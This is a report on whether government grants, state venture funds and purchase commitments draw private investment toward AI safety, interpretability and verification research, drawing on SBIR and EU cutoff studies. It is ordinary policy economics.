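# State Funding Signals and Private Investment in AI Research Directions

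## Public money, venture capital and the AI research in question

Governments fund scientific research and young technology companies, and private investors often put money into the same fields at about the same time. Economists have long studied whether the public spending attracts the private money. It may do so partly by paying for work, such as a prototype, that a company can show investors. Investors may also learn something about a company's prospects from the fact that an expert panel or a ministry chose it. The term "funding signal" refers to this information.

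Private investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, while several governments now fund research on making AI systems safe and on checking developers' claims. If public funding drew private investment into those subjects, a modest public budget could lead to much more research than it pays for directly. No study has tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

### How a venture fund works

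A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, buys shares in young companies and tries to sell them later at a profit. The outside investors, called limited partners, are mostly pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families. They supply nearly all the money, while the firm's own partners, called general partners, choose the companies, sit on their boards and help them hire. The general partners commonly charge the limited partners a yearly fee of around 2 percent of the fund and keep a fifth of the profit. A fund usually lasts about ten years. The general partners make most of their new investments in the first few years, then wait for the companies to list on a stock exchange or for a larger firm to buy them.

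Venture investors fund companies in rounds. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a company uses a seed round to test an idea and build a prototype. Once the prototype works, it raises a Series A round to develop the product and find customers, then Series B and later rounds to expand. The OECD found that early-stage deals in AI companies averaged $11.8 million in 2025 and later ones $131 million. Between rounds, investors learn whether the prototype works and whether customers, such as hospitals, have signed contracts. They can stop funding a company at each round, so they risk little on an idea until there is some evidence for it. They can also learn of a public award between rounds.

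Most companies in a venture fund disappoint, and a few successes make up for the rest. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of twenty companies. Twelve return nothing, six return what they received, and two succeed. For the limited partners to triple their $100 million in ten years, a return of about 11.6 percent a year before fees, the two successes must return $270 million, or 27 times the fund's investment in them. The general partners cannot tell in advance which two will succeed, so they want every company to be capable of a return that large.

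Much useful research fails that test. A tool that a few dozen regulators need may work perfectly but never earn its investors $135 million. A fund that closes after ten years can't profit from a theorem first applied after fifteen.

### Three ways a government can pay

A government research grant pays scientists or a company for work they have proposed. The agency takes no shares and does not ask for the money back if the idea fails. US agencies made 22,364 AI-related grants between 2013 and 2024, with a median value of $304,000, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The median venture deal in an AI company in 2025 was about sixteen times the size of the median grant.

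A government that invests through a state-backed venture fund buys stakes in companies and shares in their profits and losses. In China, these funds are called government guidance funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the investments of 1,863 of them. A government agency typically acts as general partner and keeps a veto, and the limited partners are often state-owned companies or state banks. The agency may choose companies itself or put the money into other funds that choose them. Many guidance funds have instructions to invest locally or in industries the state favours.

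Under an advance market commitment, a government commits to buying a product, or topping up its price, once someone has made one that meets a written specification. For example, a health ministry might promise $20 a dose for the first 10 million doses of a vaccine that does not yet exist. If nobody succeeds, the ministry spends nothing, and the companies that tried lose what they invested. If somebody does, the ministry will pay up to $200 million for the doses. The ministry's risk is that a company might meet the specification with a vaccine that few people want.

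| Instrument | Who pays | When | For what | Who loses if the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | A government agency | Before or during the work | A proposed project | The government |
| State-backed venture fund | The government, often with outside limited partners | In rounds, as the company grows | Shares in a company | The government and the other shareholders |
| Advance market commitment | A government or a group of donors | After someone delivers | A product that meets a set specification | The developer and its private investors |

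A scientist with a grant can start work without private investors, but a company working toward a promised government purchase needs other money until the government pays. The promise therefore achieves nothing unless investors believe the government will keep it.

### Amount, direction and crowding

Public money can change how much research gets done and its direction, meaning the kind of problem that money and researchers go to. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a US budget document, lists an estimated $11.6 billion in federal spending on computing research for 2025 and $7.8 billion in the President's request for 2026. The request would have cut spending by a third but left AI's share almost unchanged, at 36 percent in both years if one includes the AI work inside other programmes. It would also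 have changed the direction of federal research by raising electronics funding from $906 million to $1.07 billion, the only increase among the twelve programme areas.

Crowding in means that public money causes private investors to invest more than they otherwise would. For instance, an agency pays for a prototype, and a venture fund then invests $2 million in a company it would have turned down. Crowding out means that public money replaces private investment or raises its cost, as when a state fund buys shares that a private fund was about to buy.

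Private investors can also put more money into a subject without investing more in total. For example, a fund with $100 million to spend might shift $10 million from chatbot companies to security testing after a government programme begins. Anyone who counts only the security companies would see $10 million of crowding in. The shift would not help a finance ministry that wanted more investment overall, but it may be exactly what someone who wants more safety research hoped for.

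### The AI research at issue

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. No programmer writes the rules that the finished model follows, so its developers cannot simply read those rules to learn what it will do. Several lines of research try to address this problem, and they differ considerably in who would pay for the results.

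Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. The most likely customers for this research are AI developers, who could use the results to find and fix faults, and firms such as banks that must explain their software's decisions.

The word "verification" has two meanings here. Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that software or another system meets a stated specification. Makers of chips, aircraft and cryptographic software already pay for such proofs, and anyone who has to trust code written by an AI model might too. Verification of AI claims means outsiders checking what a developer or state says about its models, chips or training runs, for example that a data centre is doing only the work its owner declared. The main buyers would be regulators and governments, probably only once a law or treaty required the check.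 Neither kind replaces the other, because a company could prove its code correct and still lie about which code it ran.

In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. Security work more broadly protects models and the systems around them from theft and tampering. Companies that deploy AI have reason to pay for this work, which has attracted investors. In *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, Zorz (2026) reported in November that AI security accounted for more than a third of cybersecurity seed deals, even though the total number of those deals had fallen for two quarters running.

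Alignment theory studies what it would mean for an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended, and under what conditions one could show that it does. It mostly produces papers that anyone may use, so there is little to sell. The plausible funders are governments, charities and AI developers, through their own research budgets.

These subjects also differ in how much money they need to produce results. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate narrow areas of AI reliability and security on whether solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Tests for dangerous abilities and the monitoring of AI agents scored well on both. Eight areas scored high on the first question and low on the second. All eight were either security engineering,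 such as access control, or attempts at a deep understanding of models, including some of the most ambitious interpretability work. The ranking is rough, because the five top-ranked areas had between three and nine raters each and the answers date from early 2025. Still, a public programme large enough to pay for a good set of tests may be far too small to show an investor that interpretability works.

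### How much money is on each side

Private investment in AI totaled $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which counts venture capital, private equity and similar financing. Companies in the United States received $285.9 billion of this, about 68 times the estimated $4.2 billion that US federal agencies had for AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The federal estimate is the sum of figures in National Science and Technology Council tables.

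The two numbers measure different things. Private investment covers whatever a company buys, including data centres and sales staff. Of the $258.7 billion in venture capital that the OECD counted for AI companies in 2025, $109.3 billion went to firms in computing infrastructure and hosting. The Council's tables give $3.9 billion in US public funding for 2024, while Stanford HAI, which works from individual federal awards and includes contracts, gives about $5.9 billion. AI investment figures in general mix money already spent with loose commitments and multi-year political plans, according to *Measuring AI investment*, an OECD overview. None of these differences is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

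Public funding may not be growing, either. The White House asked for just over $2.8 billion for AI research in 2026. The final sum is probably higher, since Congress largely preserved core research funding when it finished the budget in January, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Government research budgets across all subjects fell by more than 5 percent in real terms in 2025 in the nine countries that had reported by March (OECD, 2026).

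At these funding levels, a government has little hope of changing the total amount of AI research by spending alone. It has a better chance of changing the direction of research, especially in subjects where private spending is small. Ten million dollars would add little to spending on data centres, but it would pay for a great many people to work on alignment theory.

### Why following is not proof of steering

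Public money can change the direction of private research only if it causes investors to follow, and this is hard to establish. Suppose a government starts a programme in AI security and private investment in the subject doubles within two years. The programme may have attracted the investors. Officials and investors may instead have seen the same promise, perhaps in the same published result, with the officials acting a little sooner. The government may also have joined a boom that was already under way and would have continued without it.

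In China, Beraja and colleagues found that AI companies received 23 percent of the money invested by government funds and 21 percent of the money invested by private funds. When both kinds of fund backed the same company, the private fund usually invested second. That pattern would appear if government funds steered private ones, but also if both had similar opinions and government funds had orders to invest early. The order of investments alone cannot show which explanation is right, and Beraja and colleagues present their findings only as descriptive facts.

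Booms are an especially serious problem for anyone studying AI now. Worldwide venture investment across all industries was $698.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, twice the figure of a year earlier, according to the Russian business daily Kommersant (*Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026). AI was receiving almost two thirds of all venture funding by the third quarter (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026). An AI company that won a grant in 2025 would probably have found it easier to raise money in 2026 even without the grant.

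The error can also go in the other direction. The US government says its AI research is meant to complement industry's. If an agency picks subjects that investors avoid, the companies it supports will look bad at raising money even when the awards helped them.

Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants does not by itself show whether the grants helped. If 20 percent of winners later raise venture capital and 10 percent of rejected applicants do, the grant may have doubled the winners' chances, or the reviewers may have picked the better companies. A researcher needs cases in which something other than a company's promise decided who got the public money, such as applicants who scored just above and just below a cutoff. Grant programmes that rank their applicants supply these. Such cases are harder to find for state venture funds, whose officials choose using everything they know about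 a company, and for advance market commitments, of which governments have made only a few.

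## Why a public award might change an investor's mind

An investor may turn down a company because it would lose money, even if its work would benefit the public, or because the investor fails to see that it is profitable. *Allocation and Effects of R&D Subsidies* (Tanayama, 2007), a thesis on Finland's technology funding agency, traced the usual case for subsidising company research to both problems. An expert panel's award can correct an investor's opinion of a company, but it cannot make an unprofitable company profitable.

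### Research whose benefits go to others

The economic case for public research funding goes back to Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow gave three reasons to expect private companies to do too little research. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against its failure, because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed. The inventor captures only part of the benefit. Finally, knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so any price that rewards its discoverer excludes some people who could have used it.

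Arrow gave the example of elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that property benefits from the tests, as does a rival who then examines related metals. The tester could hardly charge them all. Selling the result to even one buyer is difficult, because the buyer cannot judge its value without seeing it and no longer needs to pay once they have. Arrow expected the problem to be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly used in other research, and concluded that the government or some other nonprofit body would have to fund part of it.

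Companies pay for some basic research themselves. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg suggested that they do it partly to keep in touch with other researchers and, where the government is the main customer, partly to show that they are competent. These motives shrink the gap Arrow described, but they apply mainly to firms that already have money.

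Arrow's argument justifies public spending but doesn't explain why private investors would follow it. If a line of research pays investors too little, they have the same reason to stay away after someone working on it wins a grant. A grant can work as a signal only if investors are overlooking some profitable companies.

### Good companies that investors cannot recognise

Suppose a startup needs $5 million, and success would return $60 million to its investor. One in five such startups is good and has a 20 percent chance of success. The rest are weak and have a 2.5 percent chance. A good startup therefore returns $12 million on average and a weak one $1.5 million. An investor who cannot tell them apart expects $3.6 million from each and declines them all. To break even, the investor would need to believe the startup had at least a one-in-three chance of being good.

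A grant could change the investor's decision without changing their opinion of the project. If an agency paid $2 million of the $5 million and took no shares, the investor would pay $3 million for the same expected $3.6 million, and would accept. Tanayama's model of subsidies includes this effect. Lu, De Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Government Subsidies as a Risk-Sharing Policy Tool in Innovation Investment*, likewise treated a subsidy as the government carrying part of a company's risk.

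Tanayama gave more weight to the certification account, in which the investor learns about the startup from the award. Suppose a panel gives awards to half of the good startups and a fifth of the weak ones. Of every 100 startups, 10 good and 16 weak ones win. A winner has a 38 percent chance of being good, and its expected return is about $5.5 million, so the investor accepts. The investor would still decline if the panel were less than twice as likely to choose a good startup as a weak one.

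A public panel would not obviously know more than a professional investor. But an agency may have an advantage in technical fields, where it can compare many applications on the same problem, and it has a reason to pay for careful checking if it values benefits that investors ignore. It has more reason to check when it gives away more money, and closer checking may discourage weak companies from applying. A certificate with no money attached might therefore be less informative than a grant.

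The panel must also select for something investors want. *Government R&D subsidies as a signal for private investors* (Kleer, 2010) models an agency that prefers basic research because society gains most from it, and banks that prefer applied research because it earns more. A subsidy that shows only which kind of research a company does helps the banks very little. In the model, subsidies can increase private investment, or improve its selection, when they also carry information about a project's quality.

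In the prototyping account, investors learn from the work that the grant pays for. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argued that investors can hardly know a new venture's potential without testing it through a sequence of investments, and that the cost of these tests can change the direction of startup innovation. Suppose an agency funds a test for every startup in the field, and 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the weak ones pass. The expected return is then about $7.1 million from a startup that passes and $1.8 million from one that fails.

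Investors could pay for the test themselves if it were cheap. Of every 100 startups tested, 34 would pass, and an investor would expect to gain about $2.1 million on each of those, or about $70 million in all. Investors would therefore pay up to about $700,000 per test. If the test cost $1 million, they would not pay, and the field would get no private money until somebody else paid for the test. Investors may refuse even a cheaper test if rivals can see the result and invest without sharing the cost.

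In the demand account, the government changes the value of success. If it promised to buy the product, and this raised the investor's return on a success from $60 million to $90 million, every startup in the field would have an expected return of $5.4 million. The investor would not need to know which startups were good, but would still decline if they thought the chance of the government keeping its promise was below 78 percent.

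| Public action | Expected return on a startup that investors fund | Startups funded, per 100 | Private investment | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None funded | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| Awards by a panel (certification) | $5.5 million | 26 | $130 million | 2.4 |
| A funded test for each startup (prototyping) | $7.1 million | 34 | $170 million | 4 |
| A purchase promise (demand) | $5.4 million | 100 | $500 million | 6 |

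The purchase promise attracts the most private money, but four fifths of the startups it brings in are weak. The government would pay at least $30 million extra for each of the six successes, or at least $180 million in total. The tests would cost $100 million whatever happened, which is more than investors' $70 million gain, so they make sense only if other people benefit as well.

Real investors do not have such precise probabilities. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still agreed with most of the 1959 argument but had come to think that economists were wrong to treat research as a gamble with known odds, because often nobody has imagined the path the work will take. Certification may then matter more than the example implies, since investors have little else to go on, or it may matter less, since the panel cannot foresee the path either.

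### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts differ in when investors should respond. If they respond to certification, a winner should find it easier to raise money as soon as the agency announces the award. If they respond to a prototype, nothing should change until the work is finished, and then only companies with good results should benefit. A purchase promise should attract investors before anyone has a product. Timing is only rough evidence, though, because investors can take months to negotiate a round, so a deal that closes after the prototype works may have begun with the award.

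A company with plenty of cash can build its prototype without a grant, so the prototyping account predicts the largest gains for companies that are short of cash. The certification account predicts them for companies that investors know little about. Many young companies are both, so to tell the accounts apart, a researcher would need to find some that are short of cash but well known to investors, or that have cash but are little known.

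The size of the award can also help show whether companies benefit from certification or from the money itself. Lerner (1996), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared award sizes in Small Business Innovation Research, a US programme that gave companies up to $50,000 to test an idea and then gave about half of them up to $500,000 to develop it. If the programme merely identified good companies, those with only the small award should have outgrown similar companies with no award. They did not, and both groups grew more slowly than companies with the large award, so Lerner concluded that the money mattered. However, some companies with only the small award had probably applied for the large one and lost. That would have counted against them with investors, which weakens this evidence against certification. The economist Sabrina Howell later tested certification more directly among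 US energy startups.

The accounts also predict different things for companies that win nothing. A purchase promise helps the whole field, including companies that never apply for public money. Certification can hurt the losers. In the example, a startup's expected return falls from $3.6 million to $2.9 million when investors know the panel passed it over. A study that compares winners with losers would count this fall as part of the award's benefit, although it brings no new investment. The same study would miss the effect of a purchase promise, because both groups would gain equally.

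However, a field-wide gain may have a cause other than demand. Lerner described theories in which investors copy one another, partly because they are judged against their rivals, and so overlook good companies in unfashionable fields. A government programme might raise investment across such a field by drawing investors' attention to it.

### Sharing the cost with investors

Governments can also invest alongside private funds. *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) models when they would do so. Venture investors in the model care only about profit, but they improve a company's chances through advice, supervision and contacts, which officials cannot supply. The government counts the benefits to everyone else and prefers not to pay for companies that investors would back anyway. The model assumes that everyone knows each company's odds, so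 investors learn nothing from a public investment.

The government attracts private investors by paying half the cost and taking less than half of the shares. In the extreme case it takes no shares, so its money is a grant. Such a grant to the $5 million startup would lower the investor's break-even chance of success from 8.3 percent to 4.2 percent. A startup with a known 20 percent chance would get private money alone, and one with a 6 percent chance would get joint funding. A startup with a 2.5 percent chance would get government money if its benefits to others were large enough, and otherwise nothing.

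Companies that only the government funds are thus the riskiest by design. If they fail more often than privately funded ones, that alone does not show that officials chose badly. Bai and colleagues then tested other predictions of the model on funding programmes in 66 countries.

### How public money can push private money out

Research budgets mostly pay salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US wage data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists, so a significant part of any extra spending goes to higher wages instead of more research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

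When public funding raises researchers' wages, companies that receive none of it have to pay more too. For example, a company that spends $20 million a year on 100 researchers can afford only about 91 if their pay rises by a tenth. The effect probably weakens over time as higher pay attracts students into the field, but that can take many years. The effect also matters less to a government that mainly wants to change the direction of research.

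Public money can also replace private money directly. Officials have some reason to choose companies that already have willing investors, because these are the most likely to succeed and make the programme look good. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, proposed penalising programme managers, or at least not rewarding them, for funding projects that firms would have done anyway, but thought this would be hard to put into practice. Lerner cited earlier findings that US chipmakers substantially cut their own research spending while taking part in the research consortium Sematech. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Bai and colleagues argued that their evidence did not fit the idea that governments in general chase companies with attractive private returns.

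Politics can also distort the choice. In the model by Bai and colleagues, officials may gain personally from an investment, for instance when a company hires their relatives or takes up a politician's pet project, and they then fund companies with worse odds and smaller public benefits. Favouritism also makes awards less informative. If a third of the panel's awards in the startup example went to well-connected companies that were no better than average, the expected return from a winner would fall from $5.5 million to $4.9 million. The investor would then turn down every winner, including the good ones.

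### Why AI safety research may be harder to steer investors toward

Much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to people who pay nothing for it. Suppose a startup is developing a tool to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models. The public would gain a great deal from it, but customers would pay only enough to return $20 million to the investor. Even a startup known to be good would then be worth only $4 million to an investor who had to put in $5 million. No award or successful test could persuade the investor, because the investor would be right to decline. An award might even discourage investment if investors thought the agency had chosen the company for its public benefit, as in Kleer's model.

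A purchase promise could still work, and it would cost less if investors already knew which startups were good. The promise would have to raise the investor's return to $25 million for a startup known to be good, but to $83 million for one chosen at random. The government could also pay half the cost and take no shares. An investor would then put in $2.5 million and expect $3.1 million back from a startup that had both won the panel's award and passed the test. If the startup had only won the award, the investor would expect $1.8 million and decline. Public money would have to help in several ways at once here, while any one of them was enough for the $60 million startup.

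The same lack of profit makes crowding out less likely, because a government cannot replace private investment that nobody was going to make. Crowding out could still happen through wages. People who can do safety research can often work for AI developers as well, so a large public programme might raise their pay, and charities in the field could then hire fewer of them.

These problems matter least for AI security companies, which are more like the $60 million startup, so awards and prototypes might be enough to attract investors. They might or might not be enough for interpretability companies. Alignment theory produces so little that can be sold that none of these methods is likely to attract investors.

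## Research grants: what comparisons of winners and near-losers show

The best evidence on whether grants attract investors comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the US programme that Lerner studied. Congress created it in 1982. Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must reserve 3.2 percent of that money for small companies. Eleven agencies do so, and they awarded $4.4 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A smaller related programme, Small Business Technology Transfer, funds work that companies do jointly with universities and other research institutions. In both programmes, companies normally start with a small first-phase grant to test an idea, and winners can then apply for a larger second-phase grant.

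### Comparing companies on either side of a cutoff

Each year, officials at the US Department of Energy run grant competitions on narrow topics such as solar-powered desalination. Outside experts review the proposals, the officials rank them, and a separate office decides how many to fund. An average competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. The officials did not know the number of awards when they ranked the companies, so they could not deliberately place a favourite just above the cutoff. A company ranked second could win in one competition and lose in another because the budgets differed.

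Suppose that companies' prospects change only gradually from one rank to the next. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser would then do about equally well without a grant, and a sudden gap between them must come from the grant. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. In simplified form, the calculation is

V = τW + f(R) + C + e

where V is 1 if the company later raises venture capital and 0 if it does not, W is 1 if it won the grant, R is its rank relative to the cutoff, C is a constant for each competition, and e is everything else. The function f allows for a gradual effect of rank, so τ measures only the jump at the cutoff.

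Sabrina Howell applied this method to about 5,700 ranked applications from 1995 to 2013. Companies just above and just below the cutoff had looked similar beforehand in age, patents and earlier venture capital. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) reported that a first-phase grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported that a $150,000 grant raised the chance from 10 to 19 percent. Most estimates of the increase were between 7 and 12 percentage points, depending on how many ranks on each side of the cutoff Howell included. If the increase was 9 points, the department spent about $1.7 million on first-phase grants for each additional company that raised venture capital.

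Young companies gained more from the grant, which added 13.6 percentage points for those less than ten years old and 4.7 for older ones. It added 18 points in immature fields such as solar and wind, against 7 in established ones such as coal and gas. For solar companies alone, the chance rose from about 11 to 35 percent. The effect was also larger when US venture investors were making fewer deals. A rise of one standard deviation in the number of deals reduced it by about 5 points, more than half of the average effect. These are correlations, and something else about those years may explain them. But if they hold for AI, a grant made during the present boom would do less for a company in a fashionable subject than the average suggests.

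The second-phase grant, worth about $1 million, had no clear effect on venture capital. The estimates were imprecise and ranged from about zero to minus 4 percentage points. One reason is that 37 percent of first-phase winners never applied for it, and 19 percent of those had raised venture capital within two years, compared with only 8 or 9 percent of the companies that did apply. Companies with investors often thought the paperwork wasn't worth the trouble, so the applicants were disproportionately those that investors had passed over. We can therefore infer little from the result about what $1 million would do for a company with better prospects. It is still evidence against how the department divided its budget in 2012, when it put $112 million into second-phase grants and $38 million into first-phase ones. Even if the second-phase effect were 12 percentage points, the top of its plausible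 range, a dollar spent on the first phase would have about five times as much effect on venture capital.

### Did investors respond to the award or to the work?

Howell tested certification by checking whether the officials' rankings predicted how well companies did. If officials could recognise good companies, higher-ranked companies should have done better than lower-ranked ones among both the losers and the winners. But the chance of raising venture capital was flat on each side of the cutoff and jumped only at the cutoff. In the startup example, the investor declined unless the panel was at least twice as likely to choose a good startup as a weak one. The department's panels seem to have been about equally likely to choose either, so a sensible investor would have learned nothing from the award.

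Howell also interviewed about thirty investors, nearly all of whom said they learned little from the award. "SBIRs have no signal value," said Matthew Nordan, then at the venture firm Venrock. He cared about a grant only when it gave a company time to prove its concept. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a first-phase grant in May 2011 to model and test its equipment. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, which its chief executive credited to the testing.

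A grant might also help by leaving the founders with more cash, so that they need to sell less of the company. Howell doubted this because the much larger second-phase grant should then have had a larger effect. That left prototyping as the most likely explanation, and another calculation supports it by showing that investors would not have paid for this early work. To earn 30 percent a year on the sums the government gave out, a venture fund would have needed to own about 46 percent of every winning company, more than founders could reasonably give up for so little money.

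The case against certification has weak points. An investor who wrongly trusted the department's judgment would respond to an award even if the rankings were worthless, and investors may not know, or admit, what influences them. Howell also cites the second-phase result as evidence against both certification and the cash explanation, but it is the least reliable estimate in the study. The department does not monitor how companies spend the first-phase money, so Howell is inferring that they build prototypes with it.

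Lerner reached a different conclusion in the published version of *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999). SBIR winners grew faster over a decade than similar companies without awards and were more likely to raise venture capital. But these gains were limited to regions with a lot of venture investment and were largest in high-technology industries, and winning several awards did not help further. Lerner took this as evidence of certification, because investors find high-technology companies hardest to judge and learn little from a repeated endorsement.

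These results also fit the explanation that grants help by paying for prototypes. A high-technology company has the most to prove, usually needs to prove it only once, and needs nearby investors to show it to. Howell also found larger effects in cities with more venture capital, especially around San Francisco. Lerner's method is weaker than Howell's because matching companies on visible traits such as size and industry cannot rule out that reviewers saw something better in the winners. Studies of this kind have also reached different conclusions. Wallsten, using data from the same early years, found that the awards replaced private money. Inoue and Yamaguchi's *Evaluation of the Small Business Innovation Research Program in Japan* found that winners in Japan's own SBIR programme did no better than matched companies in sales, employment or patents.

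### Europe's certificate without money

The European Union introduced its own version of SBIR in 2014, the SME Instrument, for small and medium-sized companies. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, used the cutoff method on its larger grants, which averaged €1.6 million. Their data covered 176 competitions and nearly 15,000 applications. A grant more than doubled a company's chance of raising private equity, and winners also invested more, grew faster and failed less often.

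This seems to conflict with Howell's second-phase result, since the two grants are of similar size. But European companies could apply for the larger grant without first winning a smaller one. Promising companies therefore had no earlier stage at which to find investors and leave the program, and the money could pay for a first prototype.

The programme also tested certification without money. When experts judged a proposal good enough to fund but the budget had run out, the company received a "Seal of Excellence" to show to investors. Santoleri and colleagues found that companies with only the seal did no better than other unfunded applicants. The same experts had judged the seal holders and the winners by the same rules, so this is better evidence against certification than Howell's. However, the seal was a weak certificate. In an average competition, about 36 percent of applicants earned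 one and 7 percent won a grant, so an investor might reasonably have taken the seal as proof that a company had ranked below the winners.

The gains from European grants were larger in poorer countries and regions, whereas the gains Lerner found were confined to places with plenty of investors. Possibly a €1.6 million grant can fund a company for a year or two where investors are scarce, while $150,000 can only help it reach investors who are already there, but neither study tested this. Results elsewhere are mixed. Santoleri and colleagues cite research that found a Chinese subsidy programme had no effect on survival, patents or venture funding, and research that found a Michigan programme helped companies raise outside money.

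The SME Instrument also offered grants of €50,000 to test whether an idea was feasible. Santoleri and colleagues found that these did not improve companies' performance. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, found nearly the reverse, with only the small grants leading to more patents. They also found that young companies with grants borrowed more, and took this as a sign that lenders had learned from the award, partly because a grant that was large relative to the company had no more effect than a small one.

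The study compared winners with similar companies over time instead of using a cutoff, so it could not fully account for the qualities the experts saw in the winners. Some companies may also have borrowed to cover their share of a project's cost, since the programme paid only 70 percent. Lenders and venture investors want different things, so an award could reassure a bank without interesting a venture fund.

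### Letting companies propose the topic

From 2018, the US Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR competition side by side, which allows a comparison that energy research does not. In its "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted in detail, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In its "Open" competitions, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Both used the same review process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal separately and the budget determined the cutoff.

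Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. An Open award raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital by about 12 percentage points, of winning a military contract outside SBIR by 11 points, and of obtaining a patent by 9. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They did make a company more likely to win further SBIR awards, although that estimate is only weakly significant. Open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months.

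Open competitions attracted different companies, though. Almost 10 percent of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent in Conventional competitions. Howell and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the rules from that of who applied. Controlling for age, size and technology changed the results little. Among 507 companies that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one, an Open award still raised military contracts and original patents. The effect on venture capital was also positive, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added controls. Within Conventional competitions, winners in topics that drew more varied proposals produced more patents than winners in topics with more uniform proposals, but did not raise significantly more venture capital. The evidence that openness itself helps is therefore good for patents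 and contracts but weaker for private investment, which may depend more on which companies apply.

Prototyping does not obviously explain the effect either. An Open first-phase award ended in a report on how the Air Force might use the technology, and its $50,000 would rarely pay for much hardware. Howell and colleagues suggest that the award let companies show investors that a very large customer was interested. Some investors may also have been counting on a second-phase award, which averaged about $830,000. This is closer to the demand account described earlier. An agency that buys nothing, such as the Department of Energy in this programme, cannot attract investors in this way.

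### Choosing a direction without choosing the product

Grants on topics chosen by officials attracted private investors at the Department of Energy but not at the Air Force, where investors came only when companies chose the topic. A government that wants to steer research may find the Air Force result discouraging, but the two programmes differ in how much officials decided.

| Programme and grant | Who chose the topic | Effect on later private investment |
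|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, first phase, $150,000 | Officials, within a technology such as solar | Chance of venture capital rose from 10% to 19% |
| Air Force Conventional, $150,000 | Officials, often down to a particular part or material | None found |
| Air Force Open, $50,000 | Companies | Chance of venture capital rose by about 12 points |
| EU SME Instrument, average €1.6 million | Companies, within 13 broad subjects | Chance of private equity more than doubled |

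Howell and colleagues attribute the difference between the energy and Conventional results partly to the breadth of the energy topics and partly to the larger share of newcomers among energy winners. The breadth explanation is plausible but untested. Their examples of broad energy topics date from 2022, after Howell's data end, and Howell's 2014 draft called the department's competitions "highly specific". A simpler explanation is that a better solar panel has many private buyers, while a coating for military aircraft may have only one buyer. If that is the reason, a government can be quite specific about what it funds without deterring investors, provided that other buyers would want the product.

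For AI, this suggests choosing the problem and letting applicants choose the product. A competition for ways to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models would leave room for products that banks and AI developers might buy, unlike a competition to build a monitor for one ministry's chatbot. In an entirely open call, applicants would probably propose whatever already sells. The Air Force could accept that because it wanted useful technology of any kind, but it would not work for a government trying to move research toward neglected subjects.

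None of these programmes offers a direct test with AI companies. Howell's categories are energy technologies, and the Air Force study used its 25 technology classes as statistical controls, not to compare one field with another. The Air Force programme's best-known winner is Anduril, which makes military software and drones. Its first US government contract was an Open award in 2019, and it had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023, but one company's success cannot show what the award caused. The National Science Foundation is probably the agency most like a general funder of AI startups, because all its SBIR competitions are open. According to three participants in official reviews of SBIR, writing in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, the foundation's winners are more likely than other companies to attract private capital. But unless that comparison used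 a cutoff, the foundation may just have picked better companies.

### What a cutoff cannot show

A cutoff comparison measures a grant's effect only on companies near the funding cutoff. That limit matters less here because outcomes varied so little with rank in both US studies. It matters more for a government planning a much bigger programme, because if an agency funded eight of every ten applicants instead of two, the winners might compete for the same few investors.

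The method also misses any gain that winners and losers share, as when a solar programme persuades investors that solar power has a future. Measuring such gains requires comparing one field with another, as economists have done for the BRAIN Initiative, a US neuroscience programme. The method could also overstate the benefit of winning if losing harms a company, but this is a less serious concern in these programmes. The Department of Energy and the Air Force never publish the losers' names, so investors cannot hold a rejection against a company unless they hear of it some other way.

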